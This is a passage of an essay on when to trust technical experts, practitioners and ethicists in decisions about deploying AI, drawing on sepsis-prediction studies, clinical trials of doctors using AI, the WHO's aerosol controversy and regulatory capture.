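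Ballantyne recommends that experts never trespass on another field alone. They can ask a colleague from that field to test their answer, and can be more confident if it holds up. Ballantyne admits that it is hard for someone outside a field to tell whether a colleague represents it well. An engineer could also choose a colleague who is likely to agree, so it would be better for the housing director to pick the caseworker who checks the engineer's claims.

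### How a test score becomes a promise

People can end up relying on AI experts outside their field without anyone making an obviously foolish claim. It tends to happen gradually. Someone concludes from a test result that a system suits a particular workplace. People who didn't run the test then repeat the claim with more certainty. Eventually officials treat the people who built the system as authorities on the whole decision.

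A predictive model's score can be a poor guide to how well it works in a hospital. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that rates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, outside researchers later found that it did much worse than earlier reports had suggested. Their 2021 study found that it caught 33 per cent of patients with sepsis, and that only 12 per cent of its alerts were right.

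The same researchers measured the model's *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's model scored 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests have found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that knew one of these figures could not have safely assumed it would get the same result.

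Epic released a new version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version beat the old one at all four. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cut-off at each one that would catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the test.

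| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off score (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth, in Cleveland, has the best AUC in the table, but a larger share of its alerts are false than in Oregon, because its patients get sepsis less often. The cut-offs don't transfer between hospitals either. Michigan catches 60 per cent of cases with a cut-off of 14, and would catch fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37.

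Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient's blood count isn't back yet, so Wong and colleagues also excluded people who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. In Michigan they made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases, so catching 60 per cent of the rest means catching at most 42 per cent of the total. Epic's own tests of the new version had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, which fit well with the outside results, but a buyer couldn't have worked out the exclusions or their effect from an AUC, even an accurate one.

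It is hard to say who judged beyond their field here. Epic measured something real, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. Epic and the hospital could each have assumed that the other had checked whether the model suited the hospital. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

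Benchmark scores can also mislead about desk work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's jobs. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

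Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the leaders among an earlier set of models, averaged 65 per cent on such tasks. They also give some reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. People often design benchmarks to compare new models with older ones rather than with human workers, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the test. Epoch's tasks avoid some of these problems, but they come from one research group. The results are useful to an employer with similar work, but they don't show which model would write better discharge letters.

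### Certainty at a distance

Collins and Evans noted that people who hear only a simplified version of a result tend to be surer of it than those who did the work. Waldman (2026), in *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, describes pressures that can make experts' advice sound more certain than their findings. Experts may play down their doubts when officials want a definite answer, or emphasise the findings that help them keep their advisory role. Ballantyne adds that experts on television may find it almost impossible not to comment on subjects outside their field.

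In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones.

Hinton was well qualified to predict how quickly software would learn to read images, but his advice to stop training radiologists required other knowledge too. Radiologists also help other doctors choose the right scan and interpret it in light of a patient's history, and some carry out procedures. Deciding how many to train requires knowing how much of the job is reading images, who would be liable for a missed tumour, and whether cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans.

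The two possible mistakes also had very different consequences. Training too many radiologists would have forced some doctors to change specialty, while taking the advice would have left hospitals with no newly qualified radiologists after about 2021. A health ministry might reasonably have demanded much stronger evidence before closing a training programme than an engineer would need to make a bet about image recognition.

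Officials who can't judge software may hand the decision to people who can. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, complains that American officials have built AI policy around technologists and Silicon Valley insiders. It says they have left out almost all the other expertise they need, even though AI will affect fields as different as health care, aviation and the creative industries. Utah's board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, is a small example, although doctors did review the programme before it began.

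### Should technical knowledge come first?

Waldman, a law professor, thinks it depends on context whether a computer science degree or coding experience should give someone priority in making AI policy, but argues that knowing how a technology works can be quite different from knowing how to govern it. In separate work, Waldman examined the usual reasons for putting technical knowledge first and found many of them incoherent or biased.

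Waldman also cites Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954. The authorities drew a danger zone based on nuclear physicists' calculations of how far the fallout would spread over the Pacific. The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with 23 people on board, was outside the zone. The crew had left port before the United States announced the test. Radioactive ash fell on them during the six hours it took to haul in their nets, and they soon fell ill.

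After fallout from the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test hit the Japanese fishing boat Lucky Dragon No. 5, American doctors predicted that the crew would recover within a month. One crew member died that September. Less than three weeks after the test, the United States made the danger zone around the test site eight times larger.

Waldman concludes from the two cases that telling officials to follow the science is not enough, because expert advice affects a decision only after other people have selected, translated and acted on it. Waldman also argues that each technology raises problems outside its builders' expertise. The physicists knew about bombs, but the risk to the crew also depended on wind and on when fishing boats leave harbour. Finally, some things are too uncertain to calculate, and experts who like numbers tend to leave them out. Waldman therefore wants policymakers to consult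 more kinds of expert, including people with direct experience, and to "err on the side of abundant precaution".

The *Lucky Dragon* case is weaker support for this than it first appears. Bravo was about twice as powerful as its designers expected because they had overlooked part of the nuclear reaction. That mistake was within their own field, and a meteorologist and a fisherman at the meeting would not have corrected it, though they might have asked what would happen if the physicists were wrong or pointed out that some boats had already sailed. The case shows that the physicists needed help, but not that their knowledge deserved less weight on questions of physics. Waldman agrees that setting a danger zone requires nuclear physicists.

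The call for precaution is also less straightforward for AI than for a bomb test. Postponing Bravo would not have harmed the fishermen, but a hospital that postpones a sepsis alert may miss patients the alert would have caught. Uncertainty about what the software will do is a good reason to start small and watch closely, but it doesn't show that delaying it is the cautious choice.

### What only testers can see

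Some faults are almost invisible to everyone except the people who examine the system. Epic's first sepsis model used whether the patient had received antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so some alerts may have flagged infections that doctors had already suspected. An alert like this would look like a success to a nurse, because the patient really was ill. Somebody had to look at the model's inputs and compare the time of each alert with the time of the first treatment to find the problem.

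Wong and colleagues did something similar with the new version, ignoring any score that came after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, since those orders suggest the doctor was already worried. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients the model flagged correctly, the typical alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the doctors acted, depending on the site. Bedside experience could not have produced those figures. But they don't measure whether patients did better as a result, which would take a different study, designed with clinicians.

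The researchers included emergency doctors, intensive-care specialists and people who work on medical data. This mix is close to what Ballantyne recommends, and it is probably why they measured both the AUC and the number of alerts that staff would have to handle.

Schneier on Security's *Technology and Policymakers* argues that lawmakers don't need to become experts in technology, but that they need technologists on their teams and shouldn't dismiss technical findings that clash with their politics. This is a fair warning against applying Waldman's argument too eagerly, since a regulator could accuse an engineer of overreach to get rid of someone whose test results are inconvenient.

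Technical experts can misjudge their role. In *Policy vs. Technology*, on his blog Schneier on Security, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalls a trip to Washington in about 1993 to oppose the Clipper Chip, a government-backed encryption chip that would have let officials unlock private calls. Congressman Ed Markey agreed with the cryptographers but still wanted them to compromise with the FBI. This astonished them, because they "thought having the right answer was enough". They understood encryption, but how much security to trade for police access was a political question, and Markey had to deal with people who would answer it differently.

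Governments could rely less on builders and still get technical advice. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2026) draw on Biden administration initiatives to argue that agencies should hire more technical experts, and that the agencies that know each field should have the power to govern AI within it. A health regulator with its own engineers could question a supplier's test report without relying on the supplier to explain it. Those engineers might also judge beyond their field, but they would not have the supplier's financial interest in selling the system.

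### Warning signs

Advisers are poorly placed to notice when they overreach. Ballantyne cites psychological research suggesting that people who know little about a subject often lack the knowledge to recognise how little they know. The housing director has a related problem. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a novice who decides which expert to trust is doing something close to trespassing, because even judging how far money has biased an expert can take expertise.

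The safest signs are therefore ones that the director can see without judging whether the adviser is right.

| What the adviser does | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question about a workplace with a test score | "Its AUC is 0.92," when a nurse asks how many false alarms to expect each night | Whose patients were these, and which version was it? |
| Moves from a task to a whole job | "It ranks applications well, so you need fewer caseworkers" | What else do caseworkers do? |
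| Sounds surer than the source | The test report has a range and the adviser gives one number | What was the range? |
| Explains away an objection without being able to repeat it | "They're just worried about their jobs" | What do they think will go wrong? |
| Answers every question | The same engineer covers error rates, staffing and the law | Which of these should we ask someone else? |
| Can't name anyone in the other field who checked the claim | "We've spoken to lots of doctors" | Who were they, and who chose them? |

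An adviser can show several of these signs and still be right. Some caseworkers may be worried about their jobs, and an engineer who draws conclusions about a whole job from one task may have spent years watching people do that job. A single sign justifies a question, and a good answer should end the matter. An adviser who still can't answer after a week, or who responds by mentioning their qualifications, is more worrying.

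The director can also ask the researcher to restate the claim as a conditional. "You could manage with half your caseworkers" might become "If caseworkers spend half their time ranking applications, the software could free most of that time." The caseworkers can then say how long they spend ranking applications. If it's an hour a day, the software might save some time, but the city still needs nearly all its caseworkers.

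## Spotting a decision captured by practitioners

The caseworkers who say that ranking applications takes them an hour a day know better than anyone how they spend their time, but they might lose their jobs if the answer were four hours. The director needs their knowledge, so it helps to work out what kind of stake they have and whether it has changed their advice.

Practitioners can bend a decision for at least three reasons:

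- They protect the profession's income or standing. Caseworkers might insist on reading every file because that keeps them employed.
- They protect a doctrine. Caseworkers who learned in training that only an interview reveals real need might reject the software without looking at its results.
- The supplier pays them. A senior caseworker might praise the software in public while advising the company for a fee.

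A practitioner paid by the supplier will usually lean towards deployment, while one protecting a job or a doctrine will usually lean against it. If a city consults some of each, the debate may sound balanced even though everyone in it has a stake in the outcome.

### Protecting the trade

In 1971 the economist George Stigler proposed a theory economists now call *regulatory capture*. He argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it to suit themselves, and that occupations do the same by getting the state to limit who may enter them. Many economists had thought that governments imposed regulation on industries for the public's benefit.

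The theory relies on practitioners being more motivated to lobby than the people they serve. Suppose a rule that only doctors may renew prescriptions costs each of three million patients $5 a year and brings each of 6,000 doctors an extra $2,500. Hardly any patient will write to a legislator about $5, but plenty of doctors will help pay for a lobbyist, so the doctors can win even if the rule does no good.

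A dispute over teeth whitening in North Carolina fits the theory well. Shops there began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, and dentists complained to the state's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists. Most of the complaints were about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The board sent dozens of letters ordering the shops to stop, and they did. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board run by people who compete in the market it regulates is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it.

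In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that showing a rule suits some group is not enough to establish capture. The accuser should also say what the public interest requires, and show that policy moved away from it towards the group's interest and that the group intended this and acted to bring it about. They also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the rule than with no rule, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it.

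The dental board comes close to meeting all three demands, but Utah's licensing board, which asked the state in a letter to suspend AI prescription renewals, does not. Its members had a motive and they acted, but nobody has measured how much checking patients need, so an accuser can't yet show that the board's request would have moved policy away from patients' interests.

### Who sits on the panel

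Doctors disagree about whether women in their forties at average risk should have routine mammograms, X-rays used to detect breast cancer. Screening finds some cancers early, but also causes false alarms and leads to treatment for some cancers that would never have done harm. Between January 2005 and June 2011, medical groups published at least twelve guidelines on the question, eight in favour of routine screening and four not.

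Five of the eight panels that favoured screening included a radiologist, and none of the other four did. Primary care doctors made up 38 per cent of authors on the panels that favoured screening and 90 per cent on those that didn't. Twelve guidelines is a small sample, though, and if five of the twelve panels were picked at random, all five would have favoured screening about 7 per cent of the time.

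Even if the link is real, it has several possible explanations. Radiologists earn money by reading mammograms. They also see the cancers that screening catches, while family doctors see the women who spent two frightening weeks waiting for a second test, so each specialty gets vivid feedback about a different mistake. Organisations that already favoured screening may also have been more likely to invite radiologists.

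Industry payments don't seem to explain why mammography guidelines disagree. *Do payouts influence mammography guidelines?* (Yee) reports that a group at Oklahoma State University found financial conflicts equally rare among writers of cautious guidelines and writers of guidelines that recommended earlier or more frequent screening. But a radiologist can earn a living from mammograms without taking money from a manufacturer. Checking only for company payments would miss that interest, as well as sincere beliefs shaped by a career in one specialty.

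### Practitioners whom the supplier pays

Sponsors matter more in other areas, as the gap between company-funded and nonprofit studies of cancer drugs suggested. AI suppliers can fund practitioners by employing them, as Doctronic does with the doctors on its staff, or through consulting fees and research partnerships.

Research on doctors and AI has such ties too. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a major investor, and its senior author, Eric Horvitz, is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Two doctors graded the trial's answers without knowing which group had produced them, which is a better safeguard than a declaration of interests. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) discloses its lead author's paid consulting for Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper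 reports some findings that are unflattering to AI, including that some models' advice could cause severe harm in nearly a quarter of cases.

Disclosed ties are fairly easy to handle, because a reader can look for places where a researcher's choices might have helped the sponsor. A practitioner who doesn't mention a tie is harder to deal with, so before the senior caseworker speaks, the director can ask who invited them, who paid for the trip, and whether the supplier has seen the slides.

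### How infection specialists got the air wrong

A doctrine can distort a decision even when no one is paid. On 11 February 2020, at a World Health Organization (WHO) press conference on the new coronavirus, the Director-General said the virus was airborne, then apologised for using a "military word" and said he had meant droplets. On 28 March the WHO tweeted that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne".

The distinction affected what everyone should do. If people catch a virus from droplets that soon fall to the ground, they should wash their hands, keep a metre or two apart and put up plastic screens. If they catch it from *aerosols* (particles small enough to float), they need fresh air, well-fitting masks and less time indoors together.

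*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) examines how officials came to favour the droplet theory of transmission. Most members of the WHO's expert group on infection control were hospital doctors specialising in infectious diseases. They put great weight on randomised trials, and their experience was in subjects such as wound care, where handwashing works. Aerosol researchers are mainly chemists and engineers, and Greenhalgh and colleagues argue that officials systematically kept them off the important committees.

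The specialists relied on a rule that particles larger than five microns (thousandths of a millimetre) are droplets, which fall quickly, and that only smaller ones float. But there is no physical cutoff at five microns. In still air, a water droplet of that size takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. Falling speed rises with the square of the diameter, so a ten-micron droplet takes about eight minutes and a 20-micron one about two. Droplets can also stay up longer than this, because they shrink as they dry and the air in an occupied room is never still. Greenhalgh and colleagues put the limit for floating particles at up to 100 microns.

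*How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) traces the ideas behind the error to the 1800s. Randall and colleagues conclude that scientists and doctors had mixed up assumptions about size, distance and infection that current knowledge doesn't support. Later publications repeated those assumptions. Five microns does matter for a different question, because particles smaller than about that size can reach the depths of the lungs.

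Infection specialists also had a historical reason to distrust claims that disease spreads through the air. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues point out in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* that for most of history people believed illness travelled this way, often over long distances. Germ theory replaced this belief in the nineteenth century, and doctors who had learned that history could easily mistake the aerosol scientists for people reviving the old superstition.

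On 6 July 2020, 238 scientists published a letter saying that studies had shown beyond reasonable doubt that people release the COVID-19 virus in particles small enough to travel through a room. Three days later the WHO replied in a scientific brief that nobody had demonstrated infection this way. Members of its expert group then argued in an article that droplets and contact were the main routes. Their evidence against airborne spread was one family whose members infected each other, one hospital case with negative air samples, and one flight on which nobody fell ill.

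Officials also noticed that most people caught the virus at close range and took this as a sign that it spread by droplets. But aerosols are thickest near the person breathing them out, just as cigarette smoke is thickest near the smoker, so infections at close range are consistent with both theories.

The WHO began recommending ventilation in March 2021, but that autumn its guidance still concentrated on droplets. Many health workers had to wear ordinary masks while treating coughing patients. In Britain, better masks were reserved for staff carrying out certain procedures, who were mostly senior doctors. In Quebec, the public health director forbade nurses to wear the better masks outside a few procedures, and the nurses' union went to a labour tribunal. The judge sided with the nurses in March 2021 and called the government expert's arguments fallacies. In response, 109 health professionals,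 most of them infectious-disease doctors and nurses, wrote to dispute the ruling.

Greenhalgh and colleagues draw on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to explain all this. They argue that people who have risen to the top of a field by its rules about what counts as good evidence have the most to lose if those rules change, and find it hardest even to see them as rules. This explanation is plausible, but it would apply just as well to experts who rightly dismiss a crank. The three accounts also aren't independent. Trisha Greenhalgh argued publicly for airborne spread and co-wrote the history by Jimenez and colleagues, and two aerosol scientists, Linsey Marr and Jose-Luis Jimenez, worked on both histories.

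Carpenter and Moss might not call this capture, because no one has shown that infection specialists meant to serve themselves. The better evidence is that the specialists applied uneven standards. They accepted the droplet theory based on a family, a hospital case and a flight, but rejected the aerosol studies as too flawed. An official with no training in physics could have noticed this by listing the evidence for each side's claim.

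The official could also have compared the consequences of being wrong, as with any inductive risk. Opening a window does little harm if the aerosol scientists are mistaken. In Japan, the government avoided firm statements about how the virus spread, traced patients' contacts backwards to find where they had caught it, and took precautions against airborne spread early. In one Canadian district, officials had classroom windows screwed shut after teachers opened them.

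The nurses were practitioners too. They were closest to the patients and sided with the engineers, so a government that wanted to hear from "the profession" needed to consult the nurses as well as the professors.

### Fields that fence off questions

On his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith calls this *epistemic squatting*. A group of specialists decides among itself who counts as an expert, so it can occupy a subject for years without knowing much about it. Smith's example is a school of macroeconomists whose models bore little resemblance to reality. Other economists had thoroughly criticized the models long before, but the school kept its influence until its critics made their case to the public.

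Smith also thinks outsiders bring ideas. In one study, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to persuade people to wear uncomfortable safety gear, and each group came up with more novel solutions for the others than for itself. During the pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci, who had no training in epidemiology, argued for masks against official advice, and officials later recommended them too.

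Smith accepts that the pandemic also produced outsiders who played down the virus and spread false claims about vaccines, and a crank can accuse immunologists of squatting as easily as Tufekci could have. Smith's remark about chemistry is more useful to an organiser. Chemists can make things happen that other people can check, which literary critics mostly can't. A specialist's authority should extend about as far as the results that outsiders can see. Infection specialists' good results on hands and wounds were little help in judging how far breath travels.

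### Doctors with and without AI

Doctors often say that a professional must have the last word on anything an AI recommends. If doctors with that power do worse than the AI alone, their reasons for wanting the rule need closer scrutiny. Researchers have run many relevant trials, with mixed results.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, November 2026) gives discouraging evidence about doctors as a safeguard. Researchers gave 48 doctors an AI that classified heart sounds, then made it worse in stages, from 90 per cent reliable to always wrong. The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. They must have overruled the broken AI more often than not, but they still missed about four errors in ten, which is poor for a safeguard. Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had deteriorated. Making doctors commit to an answer first, a common suggestion, didn't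 help. It was a laboratory task, and over a third of the doctors were still in training.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial in which doctors clearly improved on the software's advice. The software suggested fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis patients. On 6,928 past patients, its choices looked better than the original doctors' overall, but not in the complicated cases. The researchers gave complicated cases to 228 critical-care doctors, and five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment. Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose the best treatment 56 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent if they had always followed it. When the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the suggested one, and that treatment was often better. Doctors without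 AI chose the best treatment 47 per cent of the time, but the difference between the two groups could be chance.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology doctors with an AI that cites its sources. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept their answer 92 per cent of the time if the citations looked irrelevant, but only 35 per cent if a citation seemed to support the AI. Those percentages come from just 48 decisions.

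In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, listed their three most likely diagnoses for difficult cases. In the group with AI, participants gave 178 answers that were wrong at first when the AI was right. After seeing the AI's answer, they corrected 85 and stayed wrong on the other 93. They dropped a correct diagnosis because of a mistaken AI only once in the 69 cases where they could have.

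The next table gives percentage scores from the trials that also allow a comparison with the AI alone. The last two trials used the same cases and scoring scheme, so their rows are comparable. The other three each measured something different.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sivaraman and colleagues, complicated sepsis | 47 | 56 | 32 |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin disease | 71 | 83 | about 88 |
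| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | 37 | 58 | 77 |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75 | 82 to 85 | about 90 |
| Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), diagnosis | 74 | 76 | 92 |

The 88 comes from the subset of questions that three doctors each rated. In Everett's trial, the AI compared its answer with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. The remaining gap between the doctors and the AI was small enough to be chance, which suggests that doctors' reluctance to take advice depends partly on how they get it.

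Nobody knows exactly why doctors in the 2024 trial gained so little. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the proposed explanations, such as clumsy prompts or attachment to a first guess, remain untested. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* found no difference in scores between doctors who pasted in a whole case and those who typed short queries, so the amount of case detail they entered probably doesn't explain the small gain.

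Doctors who ignore good advice might be protecting their self-image, but some of that advice may be good only by the scorer's standards. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues gave 101 general doctors cases that other doctors had sent to specialists. Those with AI did better than those without, but worse than many AI systems alone, largely because they left out sound suggestions. The specialists who wrote the scoring rules rated only medical harm and ignored cost. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors raised their adherence to guidelines from 50.5 to 70 per cent with AI. The paper also cites earlier findings that AI tends to recommend more tests and referrals, and that clinicians' plans are more practical and better value. A doctor might leave out a third blood test out of stubbornness, or because they know the patient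 won't come back for it.

The exam-like cases may also overstate what AI can do for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial with 9,691 real patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. According to the medical reference service epocrates, clinicians with AI wrote fuller notes and made better treatment plans, but treatment failed about as often for their patients (2.2 per cent) as for the others (2.0 per cent). The clinicians always had the final say, so the trial couldn't show what the AI would have done alone.

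### Must a professional review every case?

A little arithmetic helps to show when review is worth having. Suppose software is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Review improves accuracy if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers:

**(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s***

If the software is right 80 per cent of the time and the reviewer catches half its mistakes, review fixes 10 cases in 100. The reviewer can wrongly overturn up to one in eight of the right answers before review does more harm than good. If the software is right 98 per cent of the time, the same reviewer fixes one case in 100, and can afford to overturn only about one right answer in 98. Better software therefore needs a more discerning reviewer. (If some mistakes are much worse than others, each should count in proportion to its harm.)

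So a rule that a professional must review every case may protect people at first and stop doing so after a few software updates. The rule is most likely to be worthwhile when the reviewer knows something the software doesn't, perhaps from examining the patient. A doctor who approves refills from the same data the software used can add only judgment, which helped a great deal in the sepsis cases but much less when the heart-sound AI failed.

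The rule also disadvantages anyone who can't get a reviewer. Wu and colleagues estimated that doing nothing could lead to severe harm in 37 per cent of their cases, compared with 2.9 to 24.6 per cent for following an AI's advice. A patient who waits four months for a specialist is close to the "do nothing" group during the wait. If a medical society wants the rule for patients' sake, it should care whether there are enough reviewers and be willing to let pharmacists or nurses review the simpler cases if they catch as many errors. A society that insists on doctors but has never counted the errors their reviews catch looks more like the dental board.

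### Who pays when it goes wrong

Practitioners can fairly reply that they are the ones patients sue. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice trials in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the problem, mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9 per cent of the time for the bleed and 78.7 per cent for the cancer, more often than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. The figures were lower when jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

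A doctor who may have to defend a decision in court can reasonably want time to check it. But fear of liability could also make a doctor defer to a mistaken AI or order an unnecessary scan. Liability is therefore a good reason to consult doctors about review, but it doesn't ensure that they will review decisions well.

In November the American Medical Association asked for laws that would protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry insurance and publish performance data. If legislators agree, doctors will lose one of their better arguments for reviewing every case. They can still argue that they see harm first, as Quebec's nurses did.

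### Telling capture from caution

An interest doesn't make a claim false, so the director can't dismiss the caseworkers for having one. Suppose they ask for a rule that a caseworker must read every application before the software's ranking takes effect. The director could ask them several things:

- What could go wrong without the rule? "The software can't tell that 'family dispute' may mean violence" is a danger the city can look for. "This work needs a human touch" might be true, but it could justify keeping any job.
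- What result would change your mind? Someone who is being cautious can usually name one, even if it is a demanding one.
- Do you check each other's work this way? A caseworker could fairly answer that one tired colleague misjudges a few files, while a fault in the software affects thousands. If they have no answer, they may be applying uneven standards, as the infection specialists did.
- Could anyone else do the checking? The advice charity's volunteers might do some of it.
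- What do people in your field with less at stake think? Retired caseworkers know the job and won't lose it. Junior staff may also disagree with their managers, as many nurses did about masks.

No single answer proves capture. A caseworker can worry about both the applicants and paying their own mortgage, and may not know which worry is stronger.

The city can test the rule directly by asking caseworkers to review the software's rankings of 400 of last year's applications, including 40 that it knows were ranked badly, without telling them which are wrong. If they fix 30 of the 40 and make eight of the other 360 worse, the rule helps applicants a lot, whether or not it also benefits caseworkers. If they fix five and make 20 worse, their time would be better spent visiting people. The caseworkers should help choose the 40, since they know which mistakes matter most, and a retired colleague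 can check that they haven't picked only easy ones.

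## Settling the moral part: ethicists and the public

The test on 400 old applications can show the director whether caseworkers catch the software's mistakes, but somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Suppose a couple with a newborn applied yesterday and a man sleeping in his car applied in March. Caseworkers know what each is going through, and engineers can make the software rank either application first. Whether need should matter more than waiting time is a moral question. If there are experts on moral questions, the director should ask them.

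### Are there experts on right and wrong?

In "Moral Experts", a short 1972 article, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers should reach sound conclusions about moral questions more often than people without their advantages. They have practice at spotting bad inferences, they know what others have already argued, and they can think about these questions full time. Singer was answering C. D. Broad and others, who held that moral philosophers know nothing about right and wrong that the public doesn't, and he replied that they don't need secret information to have these advantages.

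This gives a reason to expect philosophers to do better, but not evidence that they do. The philosopher Sarah McGrath points out that moral judgments lack the usual check on expertise. Anyone can look out of the window to see whether the forecaster was right about the rain, but no later event shows whether the baby's parents should have come first.

McGrath's "The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference" (2009) also examines why it seems odd to take a moral view entirely on trust. It is normal to believe a bridge is unsafe because an engineer said so, but stranger to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a philosopher said so, while knowing all the facts about farming and being unable to say what the objection is. The philosopher Alison Hills explains this by arguing that acting morally requires people to understand their reasons as well as get the answer right. That seems especially true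 of officials, because the man in the car can fairly ask why he is still waiting, and "our ethicist advised it" doesn't give him the reason.

David Archard goes further in "Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts" (2011), though he rejects some popular arguments for that conclusion, such as that philosophers disagree too much. His own argument is that philosophers test their theories against moral judgments that ordinary people already make competently. If a theory implied that cruelty was fine, philosophers would drop it. So they rely on a skill they share with everyone else. Archard allows that philosophers may be the only people who can work those judgments into a full system, but thinks respect for autonomy and democracy should stop them from wanting others to defer to them.

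Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas swayed philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. This was true even of specialists in ethics. The result counts against the idea that training makes moral intuitions steadier, but philosophers may still be better at working out what a claim implies.

### What an ethicist can add

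That last skill is useful to the director. Suppose the software flags applications as urgent, and the city wants it to treat two neighbourhoods, north and south, fairly. Each sends in 100 applications, and 50 of the north's and 20 of the south's are actually urgent. In both, the software flags 80 per cent of the urgent applications and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others, which sounds like equal treatment.

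That makes 40 correct flags and 10 wrong ones in the north, and 16 of each in the south. A flag is therefore right 80 per cent of the time in the north and 50 per cent in the south. The engineers could make southern flags equally reliable by cutting the wrong ones to four. But then a southern applicant who isn't urgent would have a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, against 20 per cent for a northern one. When need differs between groups and the software makes mistakes, no adjustment will equalise all of these figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) makes the general point that software can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

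An ethicist can explain whom each definition protects. Equal catch rates protect people in urgent need, and equally reliable flags make a caseworker's visit equally likely to be worthwhile in either place. The ethicist can also tell the council that "treat everyone the same" doesn't settle which definition to use, or that its choice here clashes with how it allocates school places. But the ethicist can't present the choice itself as an expert finding.

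This middle view has support within medical ethics. Pilkington, Caplan and Parsi (2025), in *In an Age of Anti-Intellectualism, What is the Value of Expertise?*, want the public to defer more to experts, though prudently. They say that bioethicists generally regard people as experts, at least potentially, on their own values but not on medical science. Likewise, an applicant is the authority on whether a bigger flat is worth a longer trip to school. That expertise doesn't help much with the queue, though, because you can know your own values without knowing how to weigh them against a stranger's.

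### How bioethics committees divide the work

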